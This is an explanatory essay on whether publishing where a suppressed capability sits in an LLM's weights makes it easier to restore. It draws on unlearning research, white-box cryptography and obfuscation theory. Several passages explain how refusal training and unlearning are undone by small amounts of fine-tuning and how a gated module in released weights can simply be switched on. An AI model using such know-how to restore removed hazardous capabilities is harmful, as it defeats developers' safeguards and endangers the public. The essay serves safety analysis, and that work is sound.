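# Does a known location make a suppressed AI capability easier to restore?

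## What does it mean for a suppressed capability to have a known location?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and almost everything it can do depends on a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a text, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples that teaches the model behaviors such as following instructions or declining some requests.

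Models learn dual-use capabilities. For example, the knowledge behind a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge behind a biological weapon (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). Developers therefore try to suppress or remove particular capabilities and keep the rest. With some methods, the developer chooses in advance which weights will hold the capability. The capability then has a location, meaning a set of weights, or of directions in the model's internal activity, on which it depends. The developer can keep that location private or publish it, and several developers could agree to use the same one.

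Whether publication does any harm depends on who has the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it, and the release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month. Theft of a closed model's weights creates the same problem on a smaller scale. In both cases, an attacker who has the weights can read, run and retrain the model.

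Many familiar safeguards do not restrain this attacker, who runs a private copy of the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, and close accounts, but only for use that goes through its own computers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that access rules fail for the same reason. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, credit filters released alongside the weights with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unskilled users. Against anyone more determined, protection has to come from the weights themselves.

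### Four states of one capability

Knowledge of a programming language is a harmless example. Roland and colleagues used Lisp as one of four removable skills in a model with 800 million weights. Lisp was much rarer in their data than mainstream languages. A skill like this can be in any of four states when an attacker opens the model file.

| State | What the developer did | What the file still holds |
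|---|---|---|
| Present but refused | Trained the model to decline Lisp requests | All the knowledge of Lisp, plus a learned habit of declining |
| Gated | Confined Lisp to a module and switched the module off | The whole module |
| Deleted | Confined Lisp to a module and erased its weights | Any Lisp knowledge that settled outside the module |
| Never learned | Left Lisp out of the training data | General programming knowledge that carries over to Lisp |

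Training a model to refuse questions changes its behavior far more than its knowledge. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. When asked to judge candidate answers instead, the copies picked the true answer 90.8 percent of the time if it was listed, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model.

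Post-hoc unlearning edits a trained model to remove a chosen skill, rather than training it to refuse to use that skill, but it often leaves much of the skill in place, as refusal does. Proud and Fram also tried to remove Perl, another programming language, with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a common method that disrupts the model's internal activity on the target topic. In five runs, they edited a single layer until the model had lost more than half of its ability to write working Perl. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the loss in every run, so most of what the model needed to write Perl was still there after the edit.

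A gate works differently. In the design of Roland and colleagues, each layer has a large core block and several small side modules, and the layer's output is the sum

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the input, each E is a block or module, and each m is 1 or 0. The core always has m = 1. Setting the Lisp module's m to 0 takes Lisp out of the model's behavior while its 49 million weights stay in the file. This suits a company that runs the model itself and wants to offer Lisp to some customers only. In a released file the gate is no stronger than an external filter, because whoever holds the weights also controls the switch.

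Deletion removes the module itself. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured its effect on models built from "experts", parallel sub-networks of which only a few process any given word. They moved hazardous biology knowledge into newly added experts. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent, one model scored 80.8 percent with the new experts and 32.4 percent without them. The two versions shared every other weight, so the gap was due to the new experts alone.

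That model had also gone through a light round of RMU to clean up what the experts had not captured. This mattered because deleting a module removes a capability only to the extent that the capability was in the module. On another model, deleting the experts lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6 percent.

In the fourth state, the model never learned the capability, so, as Tse and colleagues argue, nobody can reactivate it. The usual method is data filtering, which leaves material on the topic out of the training data. A filtered model can still have some ability on the topic. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, withholding all those about deadlines. It predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65 percent of the way through training, presumably because the stories share most of their language.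 Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in the prompt, such as a manual that a user pastes in.

A suppressed capability is still in the weights but doesn't normally show. Strictly speaking, only the refused and gated capabilities fit that definition. If a capability was deleted, only the part that leaked into the remaining weights is suppressed, and a capability the model never learned has no location to disclose.

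### Locations found and locations made

One way to locate a capability is to search for it after ordinary training, by testing which weights or internal directions it seems to depend on. The result is a hypothesis, and it may be a poor one, because ordinary training scatters related concepts across weights that other skills also use. Proud and Fram tested four methods that find a location and then edit there, and none clearly beat edits or controls that ignored location.

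The alternative is to impose the location during training. Gradient routing, for instance, lets chosen data update only chosen weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia and reserved part of each block for biology: one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. A location of this kind can be stated briefly and exactly because it is part of the model's design. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights, whereas earlier experiments stopped at 5 billion. The method of Jin and colleagues falls somewhere in between, because it takes a finished model and moves knowledge that training has already spread through it.

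Who knows the location is a separate matter, and three cases need keeping apart.

The developer may keep the location secret, so an attacker who has the model's weight file must search for it. But anyone who reads the file can see a block of weights that has been set to zero.

The developer may publish the location for one model, and can do so without announcing it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes releasing a model's weights from releasing its training data and releasing its training pipeline, meaning the code and settings that produced the model. If the pipeline imposed the location, publishing the pipeline publishes the location too. Some researchers design for an informed attacker from the start. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when everything about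 it except the key is public.

A standard may also fix the same location across many models. Jin and colleagues give a small example of what that could look like. They added eight removable experts to every expert layer of models from three families. A standard might let an attacker reuse work from one model on the next, if that work carries over. Tse and colleagues describe a similar danger in open-weight models generally. When a large share of applications are built on a few base models, a flaw in one base model spreads to all the applications that use it, and nobody can make downstream users install a fix.

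### Restoration as a cost

Restoration means bringing performance on the target capability back to a stated level. This is always possible with enough data and computing power, if necessary by training a new model from scratch. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defenses can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, and Proud and Fram likewise aim to make recovery take more resources. Asking what restoration requires is therefore more informative than asking whether it is possible.

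Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give this a precise form. Fix an attack, meaning a training method and the data it uses. Let L(t) be the model's expected error on the target task after t updates, and let ε be the error that counts as success. The recovery time is then

τ = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε.

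A developer who wants to promise resistance to a whole family of attacks has to report how long the fastest one takes. Rosati and colleagues also construct an artificial model that contains no information about the target, by two formal measures, yet recovers the capability in one update. An inventory of what is in the file, like the table above, can therefore help estimate how much work restoration takes, but it can't replace measuring it.

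Shilov and colleagues measured this in models with 254 million weights. They fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia, and counted the biology tokens (words or pieces of words) this took. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens, while the model whose reserved weights they had erased needed 92 million. A model trained on data with biology filtered out needed 85 million, and one whose filter also removed related subjects such as medicine and chemistry needed 92 million. In this test, erasing the weights made the capability about as hard to restore as filtering the training data did.

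Every such figure depends on how much training the attacker is allowed for recovery. Roland and colleagues allowed about half a million tokens in their main tests, which they say models a limited adversary. The unit of measurement also matters, since a sevenfold difference in tokens can be a small difference in money. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing power and effort as rival measures, and warn that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also leave open whether obtaining suitable training data is a real obstacle. If it is, a disclosed location matters mainly to the extent that it reduces the data an attacker needs.

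The question about location can now be put exactly. Take two attackers with the same model file, the same target capability and the same level of performance to reach. One knows the location and the other does not. How much lower is the cost for the one who knows? In symbols, the saving is

S = C(not told) − C(told).

The effort counted for an attacker who is not told the location has to include the search, averaged over the places where the capability might be. Otherwise, one lucky guess could be taken as the typical effort of an uninformed attacker. If the disclosed location is correct, S cannot fall below zero, because an attacker is free to ignore it. S also cannot exceed the uninformed attacker's total effort. For the RMU model of Shilov and colleagues, that total is at most 13 million tokens of fine-tuning plus the search, so disclosing the location saves an attacker little when the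 safeguard is weak.

Measuring S requires holding the model fixed and changing only what the attacker knows. The difference between 13 million and 92 million tokens comes from comparing two ways of removing biology knowledge. The fine-tuning in that test updated all the weights of every model and did not use the location, so the result doesn't measure how much knowing the location helps an attacker.

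### Why disclose a location at all?

A developer could avoid the issue by not disclosing the location, but outsiders may want to check a claim that a capability is gone, and a claim about particular weights is easier to check than one about a whole model. Tse and colleagues hold that auditors of open-weight models need full access to weights and internal states, because attackers will have the same access. Developers currently give outsiders little to check. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

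Another motive for a known location is that one tool could in principle inspect many models, if the capability sat in the same place in each. Casper and colleagues describe today's tampering tests as inconsistent and hard to compare, with thousands of models to cover.

Another argument for publication is selective access. Shilov and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all want a single training run to yield a full version for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and a restricted one for everyone else. According to Roland and colleagues, training a separate filtered model for each of five sets of capabilities would take five times as much compute. Selective access is the weakest of the three arguments for publication, because only whoever switches the module on or off needs to know where it is.

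The case for outside checks is also incomplete. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models can't be checked like open-source software, where anyone can inspect the code and rebuild the program from it. Training does not give identical results twice and few people can afford to repeat it, so users cannot confirm that a published pipeline produced the weights they downloaded. A published location is open to the same doubt, because an auditor can look there and still not know whether the capability is also somewhere else. Attackers can read the same documents, and Zingg and colleagues cite work in which knowledge of a model's data or pipeline improved attacks.

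A developer could disclose the location of a removed capability to an independent evaluator without making it public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with the models that companies use in-house, warns that details of specific safeguards could expose weaknesses. It points to a narrower arrangement in which Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, existing internal documents for a review of sabotage risk and answered its questions.

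## What did white-box cryptography learn about hiding a secret in code the attacker holds?

Television companies and banks faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. A pay-TV app decrypts video on the customer's own device, so the decryption key, a short secret number, must be somewhere in software the customer controls. Anyone who extracts the key can watch without paying and share the key with others. White-box cryptography is the attempt to build programs that use a key without letting the person running them find it. Researchers have publicly attacked such programs since 2002, so there is a long record of how much it helps to keep a secret's location hidden.

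### Three kinds of attacker

Cryptographers classify attackers by how much access they have. A black-box attacker sees only a program's inputs and outputs, like a customer who uses a closed AI model over the internet. A grey-box attacker can also measure things such as how long a calculation takes or how much power the machine draws. A white-box attacker has the program itself and can read, run, pause and change it. Someone who holds a language model's weights is a white-box attacker.

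A white-box attacker can easily read the key from an ordinary encryption program, however strong the cipher, because the key appears in memory whenever the program uses it. *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (Chow, Eisen and colleagues, 2002) made this point and proposed a program meant to resist such an attacker.

Cryptography normally relies on Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that everything but the key is public. That makes white-box cryptography awkward, because the attacker holds a program with the key inside. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, proposed the principle for military ciphers in 1883. He did so for practical reasons, because many people have to know a design and replacing it takes years, whereas two users can change a key quickly. Publication also lets outsiders look for flaws. AES, now the most widely used cipher, has a public design, and the US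 standards agency NIST chose it after a public competition of about three years. But publication doesn't guarantee a sound design, as the broken chip-design encryption standard IEEE 1735 showed.

### An AES key spread through tables

AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, encrypts a 16-byte block of data in ten rounds. Broadly, each round combines every byte with a byte of key material, replaces the result using a public table (the S-box), and mixes the bytes.

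Chow and colleagues replaced this arithmetic with table lookups. One giant table that listed the output for every possible input would hide the key as well as a black box does, but it would take about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. They settled for a network of small tables. The basic building block merges a byte of key material k into the S-box S:

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k),

where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. On its own this protects nothing. The S-box is public, so anyone can compare T with S and work out k.

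The protection comes from encodings. An encoding is a random one-to-one relabelling of the values that pass from one table to the next. Suppose the program carries out step X and then step Y. It stores G∘X as one table and Y∘G⁻¹ as the next, where G is the encoding, G⁻¹ undoes it, and ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. Together the tables compute

(Y∘G⁻¹) ∘ (G∘X) = Y∘X.

The encoding cancels and the answer is correct, although neither X nor G appears in the file by itself.

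A toy cipher on the numbers 0 to 3 shows how this works. Arithmetic wraps around, so 3 + 1 = 0. Step X adds the secret key, 3, to its input. Step Y, which is public, subtracts the result from 3. The developer picks a random encoding G that turns 0 into 2, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1.

| Input | After adding the key (not stored) | Output of table 1 | Output of table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
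| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The last column is the cipher's output without encoding. An attacker who looks only at table 1 learns nothing about the key, because each of the four possible keys has exactly one encoding that would produce the same table.

The full design, which added further mixing, needed 770,048 bytes of tables and 3,104 lookups per block, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for a standard fast version. Because the encodings were random, two copies with the same key would look different, which makes it harder to reuse an attack prepared on one copy against another.

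Chow and colleagues conjectured that no perfect long-term defense exists against a white-box attacker, and they recommended replacing the software regularly. They estimated that each of the weakest tables had about 2⁴⁸ possible explanations, which a computer of the time could search in about three days. They warned that such counts mean little if someone finds an attack that avoids most of the search.

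### Attacks that used the published design

Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi did within two years, in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2005). They started from the observation that an attacker who learns nothing from one table alone can learn a lot by combining it with its neighbors. The toy cipher has the same weakness, because running its two tables in sequence cancels the encoding. An input of 0 gives 0, and an attacker who knows that the second step subtracts from 3 can tell that the first step must have turned 0 into 3, so the key is 3.

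The real design also encodes the output of the second table, so the attack needed considerably more mathematics. Billet and colleagues treated the tables of a whole round as one unit, compared its inputs and outputs, and combined the results from three consecutive rounds. They recovered the entire AES key in fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps, which would take a PC minutes.

Later designs did no better. One added deliberate disturbances to the cipher, and researchers broke it in 2010 in about 2¹⁷ steps. Another appeared in 2009 and was broken in 2012. A third used alternative mathematical descriptions of AES, but researchers showed in 2013 that it was equivalent to the 2002 design. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) reviews this history and reports that every published white-box version of a standard cipher had been broken.

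All these attacks required knowledge of the design. According to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, the attacker had to know what type of encoding the program applied and which tables carried out which cipher operations. A published location would give someone similar information about a language model. An attacker without this information first had to reconstruct it from the compiled program, which took time and considerable expertise. Disclosure would have spared the attacker this work, which is the saving S described in the previous section.

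### Companies turned to secret designs

Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe white-box software vendors who set aside Kerckhoffs's principle, kept their designs secret and changed them once someone broke them. Vendors usually also obfuscated the code, rewriting it so that it did the same thing but was hard to follow, although theorists had proved in 2001 that no method can do this perfectly for every program. The WhibOx contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) similarly reports that secure designs were hard to find, so some companies built their own and relied on keeping them secret.

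Keeping the design secret was a reasonable choice at the time. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should prefer a design that stays secure after it is published, but no such design existed. Developers had to choose between a secret scheme of unknown strength and a published one that attackers could already break.

There is some evidence that keeping a design partly secret protected a hidden key for a while. In 2007, the cryptographer Brecht Wyseur posted a program containing a hidden key for DES, the cipher that preceded AES, and invited anyone to find it. The design was partly secret because Wyseur had added his own improvements to published ideas. The challenge went unsolved for five years, until two people found the key independently. Nobody knows how many people tried or how hard, so the five years don't measure the effort required.

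### An attack that did not need the design

In *Design de cryptographie white-box*, Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2016) presented differential computation analysis, a method that needed neither knowledge of the tables nor reverse engineering.

The idea came from grey-box attacks on chips. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, and researchers had known since the late 1990s that statistical analysis of many power measurements can reveal the key. A white-box attacker can apply the same analysis to software, and can record every memory access without measurement noise.

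The statistics work because a cipher handles its key in small pieces. A single byte of the key has only 256 possible values, and for each one the attacker can predict an intermediate bit that the cipher would compute from a given input. The attacker then sorts the recorded runs by whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1. A wrong guess splits the runs more or less at random, so the two groups have similar averages, while the right guess produces a difference in the averages somewhere in the recorded activity. That difference identifies the correct byte, and the attacker doesn't need to know which part of the program produced it. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to compare instead of 2¹²⁸.

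The encodings should have prevented this by relabelling the bit in question, and at first it was unclear why they failed. Teuwen, one of the attack's inventors, later described the original work as the point of view of a hacker, who attacks real code and doesn't need to understand it first. The designs encode data four bits at a time to keep the tables small, and in 2019 Alpirez Bock and colleagues explained the failure by proving that encodings this small leave a recognizable pattern when the guess is correct.

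Breaking Wyseur's challenge, which had lasted five years, now took less than an hour, including the download. The attack needed recordings of 65 runs, and once it was automated, extracting other keys from programs of the same design took seconds. Against an academic design from around 2010, a laptop took about 200 seconds to record 500 runs and less than 30 seconds to analyze them. Two other public challenges needed only 16 runs each, but they were easy targets because their internal values were not encoded.

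The method works only if the attacker knows either the true inputs or the true outputs. A program from a 2013 hacking challenge applied unknown encodings to both, so the statistics didn't reveal the key. The team recovered it using algebra, after laboriously untangling the code. A program encoded this way no longer computes standard AES, so it is useful only alongside other software that removes the outer encodings.

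This history is discouraging for a developer who relies on secrecy. S cannot exceed the effort an uninformed attacker needs, and for one widely used family of designs, a single new method cut that effort from years to minutes. The method worked on software already on customers' devices as well as on new products. Any estimate of S therefore depends on the best attack known at the time.

### The WhibOx contests

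The WhibOx contests come closest to a controlled test of secret designs. Designers submit the source code of a program with a hidden key and don't have to explain how it works. Anyone can download the program and try to find the key, and designers and attackers may both stay anonymous.

| Year | Cipher or scheme | Submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | Attackers broke all of them, and the winner lasted 28 days |
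| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | Three outlasted the contest but fell 51 days after publication |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | Attackers broke all of them, each within two days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Attackers broke all of them, and the winner lasted almost five days |

*How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) reports that attackers recorded 877 breaks in a 2017 white-box cryptography contest, and that 86 percent of the programs lasted less than a day. The winning program lasted 28 days, and the next four lasted 12, 11, 10 and 8 days.

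The winning program, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, withstood attack for 28 days. It was about 28 megabytes long and had about 1,200 functions with meaningless names, most of them duplicates of just 20. It ran 4,096 AES computations side by side, but only three used the real key, and the rest were decoys with fake keys. Goubin and colleagues were the only team to break it. Four of the five stages of their work went into reconstructing and simplifying the design, and only the last recovered the key. The decoys and disguise delayed the attackers but did not remove the underlying weakness, which was that the values that depended on the key had a simple linear relation to the ones AES normally computes.

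The designers' best result came in the 2019 WhibOx contest. Biryukov and Udovenko won again, and no attacker had found their key by the closing date. Goubin, Rivain and Wang then broke the three winning programs in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (2020), using an improved statistical attack that exploits how values in a program depend on one another.

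Later editions of the WhibOx contest switched to ECDSA, a scheme for signing messages with a secret key, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In 2021, three teams each broke at least 85 of the 97 programs, which suggests that their methods worked across different secret designs. In 2024, a team called "kerckhoffs", mostly staff of Germany's federal information security office, broke 46 of 47. The organizers list no later edition.

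Secret designs usually withstood specialists who wanted the key for less than a day in 2017, and for at most 51 days in any edition. These specialists worked for prestige and, in the last two editions, a share of 2,000 dollars. A criminal group with more to gain might be faster. A casual user with no training might never succeed alone, but open-source tools for differential computation analysis narrowed the gap between casual users and specialists.

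The contests can't show how much of each delay came from keeping the design secret. The organizers would have needed pairs of identical programs, one with its design explained and one without. The published designs offer only a rough comparison. Researchers took about two years to find an attack, even with the full description available. Billet and colleagues' attack then needed only minutes of computing time.

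### Code lifting

An attacker may not need the key. The protected program already decrypts, so the attacker can copy the program, or just the part that decrypts, and run it somewhere else. Cryptographers call this code lifting, and it can work even against a program that hides its key perfectly.

Chow and colleagues had two replies. One concerned the scale of the damage. A customer who goes on decrypting films on a single compromised machine costs the company little, whereas a published key could defeat the protection for everyone. The other was technical. In place of the cipher E, the program computes

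E′ = G ∘ E ∘ F⁻¹,

where F and G are secret encodings. Other parts of the application, or a distant server, apply F to the data beforehand and undo G afterward. Someone who lifts only the middle part gets a function that is useless by itself. They also suggested tying the software to a particular device.

These measures help only if some part of the system stays out of the attacker's reach or is hard to separate from the rest. In the 2013 challenge with unknown outer encodings, several contestants found the solution without learning the key by turning the encryption routine into a decryption routine. The organizers of the 2019 WhibOx contest awarded points for decrypting messages even if contestants did not recover the key.

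Code lifting is the normal way to use an open-weight model. The developer releases the complete program, which runs on any suitable machine without needing anything from a server. If the capability is in a gated module, the attacker only has to turn it on. An unlearned capability has to be retrained first, but the attacker still doesn't need to extract it, and Shilov and colleagues did their retraining without using the location. Hiding the location protects the model only to the extent that attackers need it, and in white-box cryptography attackers often didn't need what designers had worked hardest to hide.

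### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

An attacker can check a guessed AES-128 key against one or two known messages, and a key with even one of its 128 bits wrong is useless. A capability, however, can be partly restored. A model that has regained four-fifths of a skill may be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that has regained all of it, and the attacker can track progress with test scores. In this respect, restoring a capability is easier than recovering a key. But no simple check confirms that the whole capability is back, and if ordinary training has scattered it, no short list of weights gives its full location.

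A leaked location also gives an attacker less than a leaked key does. The key is all an attacker needs, but someone who learns the location still has to act on it, and will find only zeros there if the developer deleted the module. Knowing the location is more like knowing what each lookup table does than like having the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers should assume that attackers know the location and ask what protection remains. Attackers would still have to train the capability again if the module was deleted, but nothing would protect a gated module.

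A developer could try to use the location itself as the key, choosing it at random for each model. In a block like those of Shilov and colleagues, there are more than 2⁴⁷⁰ ways to choose 64 hidden units out of 4,096, far more than there are AES-128 keys. But the number of AES keys did not protect the white-box programs, because attackers found ways to avoid searching through them. Whether similar shortcuts exist for a capability in a neural network is an empirical question that cryptography can't settle, but it gives a reason to distrust any argument that rests only on the number of possible hiding places.

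The comparison is least favorable to AI developers in how much a delay is worth. Alpirez Bock and colleagues point out that regular updates make sense as a defense only if the secret is of short-term interest, such as the key to a football broadcast. Once the match is over, the key no longer matters, and the company can send out a new program before the next match. But the release of a model's weights is permanent, and knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous stays useful for years. It also helps little that most users lack the skill to restore a capability, because one skilled person can do the work and share the restored model file with everyone else.

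## Can obfuscation hide a function from someone who holds the program?

White-box designers tried to hide one key in one kind of program, and they judged a design by whether anyone had broken it. Theorists asked more generally whether a compiler could rewrite any program so that it still works but nobody can learn anything from reading its code. With such a compiler, a developer could switch off a dangerous module, obfuscate the whole model and release it without worrying about who studied the file.

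### A program as good as a black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, defines an obfuscator O as a compiler that turns a program P into a new program O(P) that meets three conditions. First, O(P) computes the same function as P. Second, it is at most polynomially longer and slower than P, so its size can grow to the square or cube of the original, for example, but not exponentially. Third, it is a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient attacker can work out from the code of O(P), an efficient attacker could also work out only by giving P inputs and reading its outputs.

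The third condition compares two parties who each answer a yes-or-no question about P. The attacker A reads the obfuscated code, while the simulator S can only query P. For every efficient A there must be an efficient S for which

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible,

where 1 stands for "yes", S^P means that S may query P, and a negligible amount shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as programs get longer.

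Barak and colleagues limited the attacker's task to answering yes-or-no questions. They chose the weakest demand they could make of an obfuscator, so that a proof of impossibility would also cover stronger ones. If the task could be to produce a working copy of P, every obfuscator would fail, because the attacker could hand over O(P), as in the code lifting that troubled white-box designers.

Some programs meet the definition trivially. If a program adds 3 to its input, a few queries reveal the function, and reading the code reveals nothing more. Obfuscation matters only for functions that outsiders can't learn by querying the program.

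### The impossibility argument

The proof uses two small programs. Pick two random secrets, α and β, each k bits long. The first program, C, gives a special answer on one input:

C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.

The second program, D, takes another program X as its input and tests it:

D(X) = 1 if X(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

D gives X a limited number of steps, so it always finishes.

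Someone who can only query the two programs would not notice if C were replaced with a dummy that always returns zeros. C returns zeros unless the query is α, and with k = 128 a guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. D returns 0 unless the query is a program that turns α into β, which is just as hard to guess.

An attacker who holds the code can immediately tell C from the dummy by giving it to D as input. D runs C on α, gets β and returns 1. Given the dummy, D returns 0, except in the very unlikely case that β is all zeros. Someone with only black-box access can't run this test, because they have no code to give D. Obfuscation can't prevent it, because the obfuscated C must still turn α into β and the obfuscated D must still check for β. The attacker doesn't have to understand either program.

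So far this rules out an obfuscator that protects two programs at once. To extend the result to a single program, Barak and colleagues joined the two with a selector bit:

F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x).

The attacker splits F into its halves and runs the second on the first.

The proof needs one more step for circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues redesigned D so that an attacker can test C piece by piece. The redesign assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This assumption doesn't weaken the proof, because any efficient obfuscator would itself provide one-way functions. The result is a family of programs whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any working version, although queries alone don't reveal even one particular bit of information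 about it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, even one that has unlimited computing time, preserves the function only approximately, or has to hide only a single bit.

Restricting the method to simple programs doesn't help much either. If factoring large numbers is hard, counterexamples exist even among constant-depth threshold circuits, which consist of a few layers of units that each switch on when enough of their inputs do. Simple neural networks have the same form, so being a network rather than ordinary code doesn't exempt a program from the theorem.

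But the theorem doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to obfuscate. The counterexample, which Barak and colleagues call "somewhat contrived", is essentially a program built to recognize itself. The proof doesn't apply to AES, or to a language model with one module switched off. White-box AES failed because people broke each design, and a better design remains logically possible.

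*On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) weakened that hope. It showed that for every program whose behavior outsiders can't learn from queries, even approximately, and under any definition of obfuscation, there is some use of the program in which the obfuscated version leaks something valuable. These uses are contrived too, but the result means that a security claim has to specify the attacker's goal as well as the program. A claim such as "nobody can get working Lisp code out of this file within a stated budget" at least has the right form, while "the module is hidden" is too vague to prove.

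### A weaker promise that theorists can keep

Barak and colleagues also proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are equal for all numbers x and y. An indistinguishability obfuscator hides which version the developer started from. If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then for every efficient test T,

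|Pr[T(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible.

One way to achieve this would be to convert every program to a standard form, much like expanding an expression in algebra. But the standard form can be exponentially longer than the original, so the goal of iO is a form that merely looks standard to any efficient observer.

Obfuscation that meets this definition would hide a permanently disabled module. A developer could make two versions of the earlier model with a removable Lisp module. In one, the developer leaves the module in the file but fixes its switch permanently at 0. In the other, the developer deletes the module and pads the file to the same size. The two versions behave identically on every input, so nobody could efficiently tell them apart after obfuscation. An attacker therefore couldn't extract the Lisp module from the first version, because doing so would reveal which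 version they had.

Obfuscation would make the gated module as safe as a deleted one but no safer, and deletion needs no cryptography. The overhead could be worthwhile only if trusted users had to switch the module back on from the same file. The definition also covers auditors, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had deleted the module or only switched it off.

iO also can't hide anything that every equivalent program reveals. It therefore doesn't automatically protect a cipher key, and Barak and colleagues constructed (again contrived) encryption schemes in which any program that encrypts gives away the key.

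For years nobody knew whether iO was possible. Researchers proposed the first mathematical candidate in 2013, and a cycle of attacks and repairs followed. Most candidates rested on new assumptions made for the purpose, many of which turned out to be false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, then built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers already had reason to believe. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, needed only three.

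| Assumption | What has to be hard |
|---|---|
| Learning parity with noise | Recovering a secret from many linear equations when a small random share of the answers is wrong |
| Local pseudorandom generator | Telling the generator's output from true randomness, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed |
| Decision linear (DLIN) | Telling a sum of two secret numbers from a random number, when all of them appear only as exponents in a group with a pairing |

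A pairing lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers once, and cryptographers build groups with pairings from elliptic curves. If all three assumptions hold, iO exists for every circuit of polynomial size, which in principle includes a language model.

### What changed in 2026

AI systems produced a series of results in 2026 that weakened assumptions in cryptography, and some of them come close to these three.

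In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time. Recovering the seed of a local pseudorandom generator is a puzzle of the same family, so the refutation speeds up attacks on the second assumption but doesn't overturn it. The proof by Jain and colleagues requires that polynomial-time attackers have only a minute chance of success, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still far slower than polynomial time.

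The DLIN assumption is in more doubt. The Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (by kjfriedo) reports that researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem, recovering a hidden exponent, on elliptic curves. That alone needn't worry anyone who uses pairings, because a pairing already lets an attacker move the problem from the curve to a finite field, where subexponential algorithms have existed for decades.

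In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, cites a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. The 2022 construction loses its proof of security if the weakness extends to curves with pairings and allows an efficient attack, but outsiders can't yet check either condition.

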